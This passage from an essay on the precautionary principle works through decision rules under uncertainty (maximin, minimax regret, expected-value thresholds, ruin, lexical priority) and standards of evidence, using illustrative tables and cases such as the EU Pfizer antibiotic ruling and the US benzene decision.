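- Ordering: be able to compare any two actions, without preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

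The clash is between precaution and trade-offs. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows it. A patient has to choose between two operations.

| | Full recovery | Partial recovery | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation A | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Operation B | 90% | 7% | 3% |

Suppose the patient finds the operations equally good because the better chance of full recovery exactly makes up for the extra risk of death. But if a 3% risk of death is sufficiently higher than a 2% risk, precaution requires her to prefer operation A, which contradicts her judgment that the two are equally good. Peterson concluded that the principle may guide our beliefs or serve as a meta-principle, but can't be used to choose between actions.

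Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of Peterson's proof and mainly disputes its trade-off requirement, which Peterson introduced for the proof and which is not a standard part of decision theory. People who accept the principle in Peterson's sense think some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can make up for them. They therefore already reject the trade-off requirement, so it is no surprise that combining it with the principle produces a contradiction.

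He also disputes Peterson's formulation of precaution because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each action. In his example, a repair team can deal with a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. One method would kill the team in a single scenario with a probability of 10%, while the other would kill them in ten different scenarios with a probability of about 4% each. The second method is about four times as dangerous overall, yet Peterson's rule favors it because 4% is less than 10%, which no sensible advocate of precaution would accept.

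His remaining objection is that Peterson assumes we know all the possible outcomes, whereas the principle also applies when we don't. This is the weakest of the three, since the principle gives little help in those cases anyway.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since repaired much of the theorem. He drops dominance and ordering, and he considers only options with a single catastrophic outcome each, so there are no further catastrophes to overlook. His trade-off requirement is also much weaker. In at least one pair of options, the one with a sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe must still be acceptable. The contradiction remains even if people can't compare the value of a catastrophe with that of a benefit.

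Most people would let the patient choose operation B, but anyone who would has to give up Peterson's precaution rule, at least if death counts as a catastrophe. Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first, then using precaution to choose among the remaining options. The theorem is less of a problem for Steel's versions of the principle, because it is doubtful that they imply Peterson's rule. They restrict activities that could plausibly lead to catastrophe, but they don't rank every pair of options by how likely each is to lead to one.

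### Which versions survive

Manson's objection rules out taking precautions against harms that are merely possible, and Sunstein's rules out regulating every slight risk regardless of the regulation's effects. A rule that always prioritizes reducing the chance of catastrophe over any benefit is coherent only for someone who would refuse all trades like the patient's. These arguments do not defeat Principle 15, the meta-principle, or versions that require some evidence of a serious harm and apply the same standard to the precaution.

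Sunstein himself is close to this position. He suggests that weak evidence might support further research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls.

Under the surviving versions of the principle, the mere fact that a precaution has drawbacks doesn't rule it out. Ethics Unwrapped applies Sunstein's objection to artificial intelligence, arguing that restrictions could deprive society of benefits such as faster vaccine development, and that nobody can yet judge whether the dangers or the lost benefits would be worse. Under a version limited to catastrophes, the lost benefits would rule out a restriction only if there were good evidence that losing them would be catastrophic too. A permanent ban is more likely to meet that condition than a requirement to test systems before release.

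The same reasoning applies to the roof coating. Suppose a regulator keeps a product off homes if there is some scientific evidence that using it, or going without it, could kill or permanently injure people. The restriction fails the consistency test in a city with deadly summers and no other way to cool the houses, because heat kills people too, but it passes if white paint would cool the houses just as well.

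## Which rule of choice can justify precaution when probabilities are unknown?

A regulator who requires some evidence of serious harm still has to choose between options such as the glass-flake coating, white paint and another year of testing. If she has no probabilities for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, she needs a different rule or a way to use rough estimates. Philosophers and economists have proposed several approaches, and two of the best known can lead to opposite choices in the same case.

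### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To apply it, a person has to know the possible outcomes and rank them from best to worst, but doesn't need probabilities or any measure of how much better one outcome is than another. In this example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, higher numbers are better.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
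|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin selects A, which yields 8 less than B in the first scenario and 1 more in the second. It would still select A if the first scenario had a probability of 99%, even though A's expected value would then be 6.99 and B's 14.9.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known counterexample to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone with a terrible job in New York is offered a wonderful one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires this person to keep the terrible job, so it is absurd as a general rule.

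Concentrating on the worst case might still be reasonable in special cases. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for doing so: ambiguity aversion, the idea that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable, and risk avoidance, the idea that worse scenarios deserve more attention than better ones. Harsanyi's traveller can look up how often planes crash, so only extreme risk avoidance would keep him in New York. Ambiguity aversion could justify caution about glass flakes, because nobody can look up how often they scar human lungs.

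In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out four conditions under which maximin is reasonable. He took them from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice.

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
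4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

The roof coating meets all four in a town where white paint cools houses nearly as well. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flakes are harmless | Flakes scar lungs | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-flake coating | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| White paint | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Gardiner's conditions support maximin here because nobody has measured the exposure, the extra cooling is worth only 1, scarred lungs are unacceptable, and the mouse study makes them a credible threat. Maximin selects the paint, and few people would object. In the city with deadly summers and no other way to cool the houses, the guaranteed minimum would also be unacceptable, so the conditions would no longer support maximin.

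The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the second condition as saying that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues from justice for using maximin on climate change. If a government takes precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, it has wasted money. If it takes none and the climate changes catastrophically, the worst-off people in later generations will be far worse off than the waste would have made anyone. McKinnon thinks justice gives priority to the worst-off, and concludes that the government should take the precautions even though nobody knows the odds. Her argument gives no reason for precaution to someone who doesn't accept that priority.

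Gardiner supports his version with everyday cases, such as buying insurance. Insurance is an odd example, because insurers have good statistics on house fires and the ordinary theory of risk already explains why people insure against them. *There is no core to precaution* disputes that his rule matches our intuitions, even about the central cases. It argues that no single decision rule captures precaution, and that a variety of practices from navigation match it better. This counts against treating Gardiner's rule as the core of all precaution, but the rule could still be right about the roof coating.

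The result also depends on how people divide up the decision, which is a more practical difficulty. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, warned that local caution may add up to global incaution. Suppose a hundred farmers around a lake each fear losing a harvest to blight. One farm's spray barely affects the water, so the worst outcome for each farmer is the lost harvest, and maximin requires each of them to spray. Together they poison the lake that everyone drinks from. If they had applied the same rule to the whole valley, they would not have sprayed.

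### Minimax regret

Unlike maximin, minimax regret takes into account what people give up by playing safe. The regret of an outcome is the best result any option would have given in the same scenario, minus the actual result. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Hansson used the example of a dying lake to compare the two rules. Nobody fully understands why the lake is dying, and the authorities can either add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think only iron acetate will save the lake, others think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die whatever anyone does. The iron acetate would also do some harm to land animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

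| Value of each outcome | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because a dead lake is better than a dead lake and sick animals. (The encyclopedia prints 5 in the first cell, but its own regret figures show that it means −5.)

| Regret | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
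|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Minimax regret selects adding the iron, because failing to save a lake that could have been saved is the bigger mistake. Hansson thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst case, so he regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice here. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. They also show that it can recommend a measure that may not work, provided the damage without it would be large enough.

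Hansson is probably right about the word "precaution", but his answer is hard to accept as advice. Maximin rejects the iron because of the one scenario in which the lake is already lost, and the same reasoning would rule out almost any treatment that has side effects and might fail.

Minimax regret has two drawbacks. It requires measuring how much better one outcome is than another, because subtracting one rank from another is meaningless. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which of the existing options it recommends. Suppose a consultant suggests adding lime, which would make matters much worse if the first opinion is right (−20) but limit the damage to −8 if either of the other two is right. The largest regret is now 15 for lime, 9 for iron and 7 for doing nothing. The authorities reject the lime, but they also switch from adding iron to doing nothing, although they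 have learned nothing new about either.

### Expected value and its threshold

Both rules ignore how likely the scenarios are, which is surely what most people would ask about first in the lake example. The iron costs 5 in every scenario and saves 12 in one of them, so it is worth adding, on average, if the first opinion has more than a 5 in 12 chance (about 42%) of being right.

The same reasoning gives a general threshold. Suppose a measure costs C and would avert a loss L, and the harm has probability *p*. Taking the measure costs C for certain. Leaving it out has an expected cost of *p* × L. The measure is worth taking when *p* × L is greater than C, which means:

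*p* > C / L

The table gives the thresholds for the earlier example of a safeguard and a ban.

| Choice | Cost (C) | Loss averted (L) | Threshold (C/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard instead of nothing | 5 | 1,500 | 0.3% |
| Ban instead of nothing | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3% |
| Ban instead of the safeguard | 95 more | 1,500 more | 6.3% |

The ban therefore became the better choice once Carla's warning raised the probability from 1%, which is above only the first threshold, to about 8%, which is above all three.

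People who use the threshold only need to know whether the probability of harm is above or below it, not its exact value. If the threshold is below 2%, a toxicologist who puts the chance of harm at 2% and one who puts it at 30% should both support the safeguard.

This also explains why Gardiner's conditions work. Choosing the paint gives up 1 unit of cooling and averts a drop of 110, from 10 to −100, so its threshold is 1/110, or about 0.9%. Gardiner's second condition keeps C small and his third makes L large, so the threshold is low. His fourth condition makes it reasonable to think the probability is above that threshold.

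The philosopher Greg Bognar argues on similar grounds that we can do without maximin. When probabilities are unknown, he treats all the outcomes as equally likely and maximises expected utility. He claims this gives the same answers as Gardiner's rule wherever that rule applies. Critics object that equal probabilities are made up, and they are right, because the numbers depend on how we list the outcomes. Listing them as "harmless" and "harmful" gives harm a probability of one half, but listing them as "harmless", "scars lungs" and "causes cancer" gives it two thirds. This makes no difference for the coating, because both are far above 0.9%. If the threshold were 60%, the decision would depend on which list we used.

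In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik gives an example of what people lose by refusing to use rough probabilities. A company has two new pesticides, each with one preliminary study. The first looks very likely to cause cancer, and the second shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst until the science is settled has to treat both as carcinogens and spend as much on controlling one as the other. Tomasik would instead give the first a 0.9 chance of being carcinogenic and the second a 0.4 chance. The second number seems high for a pesticide whose only study found no sign of cancer, but even with inaccurate numbers, the regulator would send inspectors to the pesticide more likely to cause it.

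Sometimes reasonable estimates of the probability of harm fall on both sides of the threshold for acting. If a measure is worth taking above 5% and the estimates run from 1% to 20%, expected value gives no answer until somebody picks a number. A person who is averse to ambiguity would pick 20%. This is much less pessimistic than maximin, which in effect puts the chance of the worst outcome at 100%.

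Some critics have deeper objections to expected value. Chisholm and Clarke think it is useful only when the probabilities and outcomes are within the normal range of human experience, as they are with car insurance. Randall argues that it relies on gains and losses averaging out over many cases, which can't happen with a catastrophe that occurs once. Hansson objects that it adds up costs and benefits without regard to who gets them, so a factory's profits can offset its neighbours' lung damage. Hansson's objection would be just as strong if every probability were known. The other two are good reasons to distrust a precise estimate for an unprecedented event, but they don't show that a regulator should ignore the difference between a 1% chance and a 20% chance.

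### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between acting and not acting, but often people can also wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a reversible option has extra value, called quasi-option value, when people are uncertain, expect to learn more later, and might otherwise do something irreversible. For example, a government that cuts down a rainforest now loses the chance to make that decision in ten years, when it may know more.

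Suppose a new technology brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, with a 5% chance of danger. Waiting a few years reduces the gain to 8 but reveals whether the technology is safe, so people adopt it only if it is.

| | Safe (95%) | Dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 10 | −100 | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |
| Wait, then decide | 8 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

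Adopting now is better than a permanent ban, but waiting is better than both, even for someone without an unusual fear of losses. Waiting is better than adopting now whenever the chance of danger is above about 2%, whereas a permanent ban is better than adopting now only above about 9%. A warning may therefore justify a delay even when it is too weak to justify a ban.

But delay is valuable only for what people learn during it. If they learn nothing, they take the same risk later for a smaller benefit. Adopting then is worth 7.6 − 5 = 2.6, which is 1.9 less than adopting at once.

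A delay can be worthwhile even if tests during it detect only some of the dangerous technologies. If the tests give no false alarms, then on these numbers they need to detect more than 38% of the dangerous ones. A five-year delay would have failed this condition for asbestos if officials had spent it counting cases of mesothelioma, which takes decades to appear. They would have learned much more by examining the lungs of people who had worked with asbestos for twenty years.

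The value of waiting also depends on how hard it is to undo a mistake. If people could withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble and lose only 10 instead of 100, adopting now would be worth 9 and waiting would still be worth 7.6, so trial and error would be the better policy, as More and Wildavsky argued. Sometimes waiting is the irreversible choice, as with greenhouse gases, which Chisholm and Clarke point out stay in the atmosphere for a century or more after being released during a delay.

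Although Tomasik rejects the rule of assuming the worst, he uses a similar argument for going slowly with fundamentally new technologies. His example is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build things atom by atom. If it works, people can enjoy it for billions of years, so a short delay loses very little, while a disaster could be permanent. He adds that careful people can't wait indefinitely if less careful ones are going ahead, because the careful ones may need to develop safety measures in time. He would prefer both groups to agree on controls.

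### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that for some losses people should not weigh costs and benefits at all. A gambler who loses all his money, rather than part of it, cannot keep betting to win it back, which probability theorists call ruin. They apply this idea to irreversible harms that would spread through a whole system, such as human extinction.

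Their main argument is that repeated exposure raises the chance of ruin. If each exposure has an independent chance *p* of causing ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of ruin each time | After 1 | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Each gamble may look reasonable on its own, and anyone who accepts one has the same reason to accept the next. By this argument, people must treat any real risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

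This is a strong argument against accepting such gambles indefinitely. It is weaker against a single gamble, since a society could set a limit on the total risk of ruin it will accept and stop when it reaches that limit. The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same for each exposure. If the risk starts at 1% and engineers halve it after each exposure, the total never goes above 2%.

"The Precautionary Principle," a paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, argues that permanent destruction does infinite harm, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every possible benefit. To keep this from forbidding everything, the paper limits the principle to harms that could spread worldwide. This excludes crossing the road, which risks only one life. The paper also exempts vaccines and small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents are local and well studied, but it would apply the principle to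 nuclear power on a large scale. It applies the principle to genetically modified crops because they can breed with wild plants and because farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas. It argues that changes made by traditional breeding spread slowly enough for harmful ones to die out locally.

These limits make the principle usable, but they also show where it needs more evidence. A crop's ability to spread means that any harm it did would be widespread, but not that it does harm. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, an article on Read's website, compares ruin to jumping off a two-storey building, which will kill anyone who does it often enough. We can say this about jumping because we know that each jump is dangerous. If one exposure has no chance of causing ruin, ten thousand exposures have none either, and the two sides disagree about whether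 a given crop has such a chance.

Refusing a technology may also carry a risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues consider one version of this objection, that the world may face famine without genetically modified crops. They call this argument a "deceitful strategy" and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies, and propose using less American corn for fuel. If they are right about hunger, this is a good answer, because there is a safer way to feed people. It doesn't help when refusing the technology could also be ruinous, for example if the technology could protect humanity from a plague.

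| | Ruin caused by the technology | Ruin caused by the plague | Total chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 1% | 1% | About 2% |
| Refuse | 0% | 3% | 3% |

If ruin is infinitely bad, both options have an infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs can't show which is better. Anyone who compares the last column instead will adopt the technology. A general objection to this kind of intervention is that adding something to a complex system may create new dangers, so it is better to remove whatever is causing the threat. That is often wise, but it doesn't help with a threat like a plague, which people can't remove by doing less.

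A rule that Peterson proposed in 2003 has a similar problem. It rules out every option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Here it would rule out both options and leave nothing to choose from.

### Ranking catastrophe first

Some philosophers have tried to give priority to avoiding catastrophe without using infinite numbers. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches developed one such model, and *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha 2023) extended it to dividing resources among several possible catastrophes. The model uses lexical utilities, which rank options as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. People compare options first by their probability of catastrophe, and compare ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie.

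| | Chance of catastrophe | Ordinary benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| Option B | 1.9% | 10 |
| Option C | 1.9% | 20 |

The model rules out A and then ranks C above B. It also yields an answer in the plague example, which is to adopt the technology.

Rejecting A because it raises the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point may be right if the catastrophe is human extinction. But the model would also reject A if the difference were one in a trillion. In 2008 some critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Its operators replied that nature had produced such collisions many times without harm. They had good reason to be confident, but not to put the probability at exactly zero. Under the lexical rule, even a minute extra chance of catastrophe would have ruled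 out the experiment, however much physicists could learn from it.

Many catastrophes are also a matter of degree. If a million deaths are a catastrophe and 999,999 are not, then a single death determines whether benefits can outweigh the loss. If the boundary is left vague, a series of small steps, each worth taking for its benefits, may lead to an outcome that the rule forbids.

Defenders of lexical utilities avoid Peterson's theorem, and similar results proved in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018), because they reject the trade-offs that lead to the contradiction. They can also argue on practical grounds that when nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the probabilities, a simple rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first may lead to better decisions than a calculation based on guesses. This is a good reason to use the rule when differences in risk are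 large, but not to give up great benefits for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk.

### Which outcomes belong in the table

Each of these rules starts from a list of outcomes, and someone has to decide what goes on it. A maker of glass-flake coatings could add a scenario in which the pigment in white paint turns out to cause a fatal disease. There is no evidence for this, but it is possible.

| | Flakes are harmless | Flakes scar lungs | Pigment is deadly |
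|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-flake coating | 10 | −100 | 10 |
| White paint | 9 | 9 | −200 |

Maximin now selects the coating, whose worst outcome is −100. Minimax regret also selects the coating, because its largest regret is 109, compared with 210 for the paint. If the disease were bad enough to count as a catastrophe and scarred lungs were not, the lexical rule would select the coating as well. Expected value is less sensitive to the new scenario, which lowers the value of the paint by about 0.0002 if its probability is one in a million. But somebody had to supply that probability, and if the disease could kill everyone on Earth, even one in a million might reverse the choice.

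Gardiner's fourth condition would exclude the deadly pigment from the table. According to Hopster, all scholars working on the principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility before precaution is warranted. They have found it much harder to say what makes a possibility realistic. Hansson concluded that far-fetched scenarios have to be left out, but that it is difficult to draw the line in a principled way.

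## How strong must the evidence be, and who must supply it?

The story about the deadly pigment is what Hansson calls a mere-possibility argument, in which a conclusion about what to do rests only on the fact that something could happen. Hansson suggests looking for an opposite possibility before taking such an argument seriously. One is easy to find here, as it was for Manson's imagined catastrophes, because the pigment might also prevent a fatal disease.

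Proof is too high a bar, because for slow diseases it comes decades after the exposure. *Taking action on developmental toxicity*, which argues that doctors and scientists have a duty to protect children from toxic chemicals, adds that people who wait for proof often commit the fallacy of treating a substance as harmless because nobody has proved it harmful. The article proposes replacing proof beyond reasonable doubt with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the harm is more likely than not.

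A preponderance of the evidence is a better standard, but it is still far too demanding for cheap precautions. The safeguard in the earlier example was worth its cost whenever the probability of harm was above 0.3%, yet a regulator who applied this standard would reject it even at 40%. Civil courts can use the standard because wrongly favouring one party is usually about as bad as wrongly favouring the other. But when a cheap safeguard could prevent a grave harm, leaving it out by mistake is much worse than adopting it by mistake.

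The plausibility threshold therefore has to be between a bare possibility and a probability of one half. It determines whether a claim should be considered. How much to sacrifice because of the claim is a separate question that depends on the costs.

### Resnik's criteria for a plausible threat

Resnik argues that people should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and he requires scientific arguments that the threat is credible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of his criteria for judging these arguments: coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent, precision and simplicity. The table applies these criteria to Carla's claim about the glass flakes and to the story about the pigment.

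| Criterion | Glass flakes scar people's lungs | White pigment causes a fatal disease |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence: does it fit what scientists already accept? | Yes, since other fine mineral dusts injure lungs | Poorly, since people have lived with white walls for generations and doctors know of no such disease |
| Explanatory power: does it account for anything observed? | The scarred mice | Nothing, since there are no unexplained deaths |
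| Analogy: does the product resemble a known hazard? | Asbestos particles are also small and sharp | Nobody has pointed out a resemblance |
| Precedent: has something like this happened before? | A building material has scarred lungs before | White lead, an older pigment, poisoned painters |
| Precision: does it say what will happen, and how? | It names the organ, the injury and the route | It names neither the disease nor the route |
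| Simplicity: how much must we assume? | That flakes come loose and people breathe in enough of them | An unknown disease, and a reason why nobody has noticed it |

The pigment story has some support because white lead was poisonous. But that is weak evidence about a modern pigment unless someone shows that the two are chemically alike. Carla's claim does well on every row, but it is plausible rather than established because nobody has measured the exposure.

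Resnik stresses that a plausible threat need not be even minimally probable, so people can accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. The criterion of precision shows how this can happen. Ruth's claim that the coating will hurt somebody somehow must be at least as probable as Carla's, since it is true whenever Carla's is. But Carla's is more plausible in Resnik's sense, because it fits with other knowledge and anyone can test it. Each detail she adds makes her claim easier to test but less likely to be true as a whole.

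A regulator therefore can't use the criteria to decide how large a precaution to take. Resnik leaves that to his requirement that measures be reasonable, which includes being effective, cost-effective and proportional to the threat. But nobody can judge whether a measure is proportional without at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is, and a threat can meet all six criteria when nobody has one. The criteria are more useful for deciding which claims to investigate than for deciding on a ban.

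They can also be too strict. In 1899 Montague Murray's patient said that the others from his workroom were dead. The patient could offer no mechanism and there was little precedent, so his story would have scored badly on several rows. It still justified a visit to the factory, because so many deaths in one room would have been very surprising if the dust had been harmless.

### False positives and false negatives

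Any standard of evidence short of certainty will sometimes give the wrong answer. A false positive is a safe technology judged dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous one judged safe. Virus scanners make both mistakes. A scanner that blocks anything slightly suspicious will stop some harmless programs, and one that blocks only known viruses will let new ones through.

Scientists ordinarily guard mainly against false positives. They start by assuming that a substance has no effect, and by convention they reject this assumption only if a harmless substance would produce such striking results less than 5% of the time. This limits how many harmless substances they wrongly judge harmful, but not how many dangerous ones they miss, and small studies can miss most of them.

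Suppose regulators test 1,000 substances, 100 of them dangerous, and can choose between a strict standard and a lenient one. The detection rates are invented.

| Standard | Harmless substances flagged | Dangerous substances flagged | False positives (of 900) | False negatives (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 50% | 45 | 50 |
| Lenient | 20% | 80% | 180 | 20 |

The lenient standard produces 135 more false positives and 30 fewer false negatives. It is the better choice if missing a dangerous substance is more than 4.5 (135/30) times as bad as restricting a safe one.

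That figure depends on how common dangerous substances are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the lenient standard would add about 149 false positives and prevent 3 false negatives, so a false negative would have to be about 50 times as bad as a false positive to justify it. Someone who wants a lenient standard for new technologies therefore needs some idea of how often past alarms were false.

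The harm from each error also varies from case to case. If the regulator wrongly restricts the glass-flake coating in a town with mild summers, people's bedrooms are slightly warmer, but if she wrongly withholds the only treatment for a fatal disease, people die. A general rule of preferring false positives is reasonable for things people can easily do without, but it can be deadly for medicines.

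A larger study can reduce both errors at once, but it takes time, and meanwhile the regulator has to either allow the product or keep it off the market.

### Who should lower the bar?

Even if the consequences favour a lenient standard of evidence, it isn't obvious who should apply it. Laboratories could report a hazard on weaker evidence, or they could keep their usual standards while officials act on less conclusive reports.

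Harris and Holm object to discounting one side's evidence. They add that doing so would create false beliefs, which would hold back science and in the end do more harm than good. This objection is strong if the false beliefs end up in textbooks, because a chemist who wrongly believes that glass flakes are toxic will design the next experiment badly.

Stephen John thinks regulatory science and ordinary science can justifiably use different standards of evidence because they have different aims. Researchers seeking the truth can wait for more evidence, but regulatory science aims to reduce harm, and officials must decide how to treat a substance while the research continues. On his view, a toxicologist advising a ministry may properly report a danger that she would not yet publish as a discovery.

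Peterson's theorem was directed at precaution as a rule for choosing between actions, but he defends precaution as a rule about belief. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* describes his view as including a preference for false positives and an "ecumenical principle" that officials should consider all expert views. He applies this only to decision-makers, not to scientists. He thinks officials should try to acquire beliefs that are likely to protect health, and that it matters less whether those beliefs are true.

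*Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, which defends a related view, borrows an example from John. In the 1990s, British officials had to decide whether to believe that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) was connected with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. Their answer would affect decisions about slaughtering millions of cattle and banning beef exports.

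The example shows how much an official's standard of evidence can matter, but it doesn't show that protective beliefs are better than accurate ones. People use the same belief for many decisions. A minister who persuaded himself that the link was certain, to justify the slaughter, might also cut the budget for studying whether the link existed. He could get the protection Peterson wants by judging the link uncertain and ordering the slaughter anyway.

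Scientists can't easily leave every value judgement to others. Luján and Todt (2011), in *Precaution*, describe critics who hold that risk assessment already includes such judgements. To estimate the danger to people from a study of mice, scientists have to choose a model of how the effect changes with the dose, and the data often fit several models. These critics want scientists to make such choices with the protection of health in mind. They would also accept quick tests and a judgement of the evidence as a whole, because insisting on accurate numbers delays decisions.

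They are right that a risk estimate depends on such choices, but building caution into the estimate brings back the problem of counting the same danger twice. If three assumptions each overstate the risk tenfold, the final estimate is a thousand times too high. Scientists can avoid this by publishing the range of results from reasonable models, so that officials can decide how much of that range to guard against.

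### The European Commission's guidelines

Officials and courts have had to turn these ideas into working rules. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how the Commission, the EU's executive, meant to use the principle, which the EU's treaty mentioned but did not define. It was partly meant to stop governments from using precaution to disguise protectionism.

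Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a potentially harmful effect and obtain a scientific evaluation as complete as the data allow. The principle applies only if the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine but gives reasonable grounds for concern. Officials may not use the lack of a proven causal link or a numerical estimate of the risk to justify doing nothing. They should also consider minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are recognised as credible and reputable.

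Under these rules, the authority that wants to act must supply the evidence, at least at first. The mouse study would probably be enough for the glass flakes once scientists had evaluated it. Ruth's remark that the coating is new would not be enough, because it doesn't identify a harmful effect.

The guidelines say much less about how strong the grounds for concern must be. The European Commission calls the choice of an acceptable level of risk "eminently political" and allows responses from funding research to a total ban. Measures must not aim at zero risk, and they must be proportionate, consistent with those taken in similar cases, and open to revision as the science develops.

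The Commission also distinguishes the caution that scientists build into their estimates, such as safety factors, from the precaution that officials apply afterwards. It concedes that combining worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk, but says this gives some reassurance that the risk has not been underestimated.

### The Pfizer judgment

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, banned four antibiotics as additives in animal feed. Farmers had used low doses of them to make animals grow faster, and doctors used the same antibiotics to treat human infections. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so the drugs would stop working.

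Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, and asked the European Court of First Instance to annul the ban. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the official support for the ban was weak. Denmark had banned virginiamycin based on a report from its veterinary laboratory, but the laboratory had admitted that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors were not yet using that class of antibiotics. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It said that a full risk assessment required figures for how much resistance was passing from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that it contained nothing new.

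The Council went ahead, and the court upheld its decision in 2002. The judges did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real, since waiting for the harm to appear would have defeated the purpose of precaution. But they ruled that a preventive measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified.

They reasoned that science cannot prove that an additive poses no risk, now or in the future. If a hypothetical risk were enough, the Council could ban any additive it liked, and no company could ever prove the Council wrong. According to the court's press release, in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a risk involves some probability that the harm will occur.

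The EU institutions had to show that they had made as thorough a scientific assessment as they could, and that it gave them enough reason to conclude there was a risk. They could cite three studies supporting a link, and bodies such as the World Health Organization that had recommended ending the practice. They could depart from their own committee's opinion, but only by giving reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

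The judges then left the institutions considerable freedom. They asked only whether the institutions had made a manifest error and declined to choose between the two scientific views. The Council's case was stronger because resistance is virtually irreversible.

The court went further in a companion case. Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics, complained that the committee had never given an opinion on its product. The court accepted that the institutions could rely on research into similar antibiotics. In Resnik's terms, the institutions were arguing by analogy, and the court allowed it because they had real evidence about the drugs they were comparing.

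Segnana thinks the court drew the line between science and politics in the right place, because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should accept. That is a good reason to let the Council choose the acceptable level of risk, but a weaker reason to let it overrule a committee on whether the evidence shows a risk at all. The main protection against abuse is the requirement that the Council give reasons as scientific as the committee's.

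### The benzene decision

Twenty-two years earlier, American judges had required stronger evidence. Benzene is an industrial solvent that causes cancer at high exposures. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

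The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, which only two other justices joined in full and one more joined in part. It held that OSHA must first find that the existing exposure posed a significant risk of material harm to health. Evidence of cancer at high doses did not show that workers were at significant risk at 10 parts per million.

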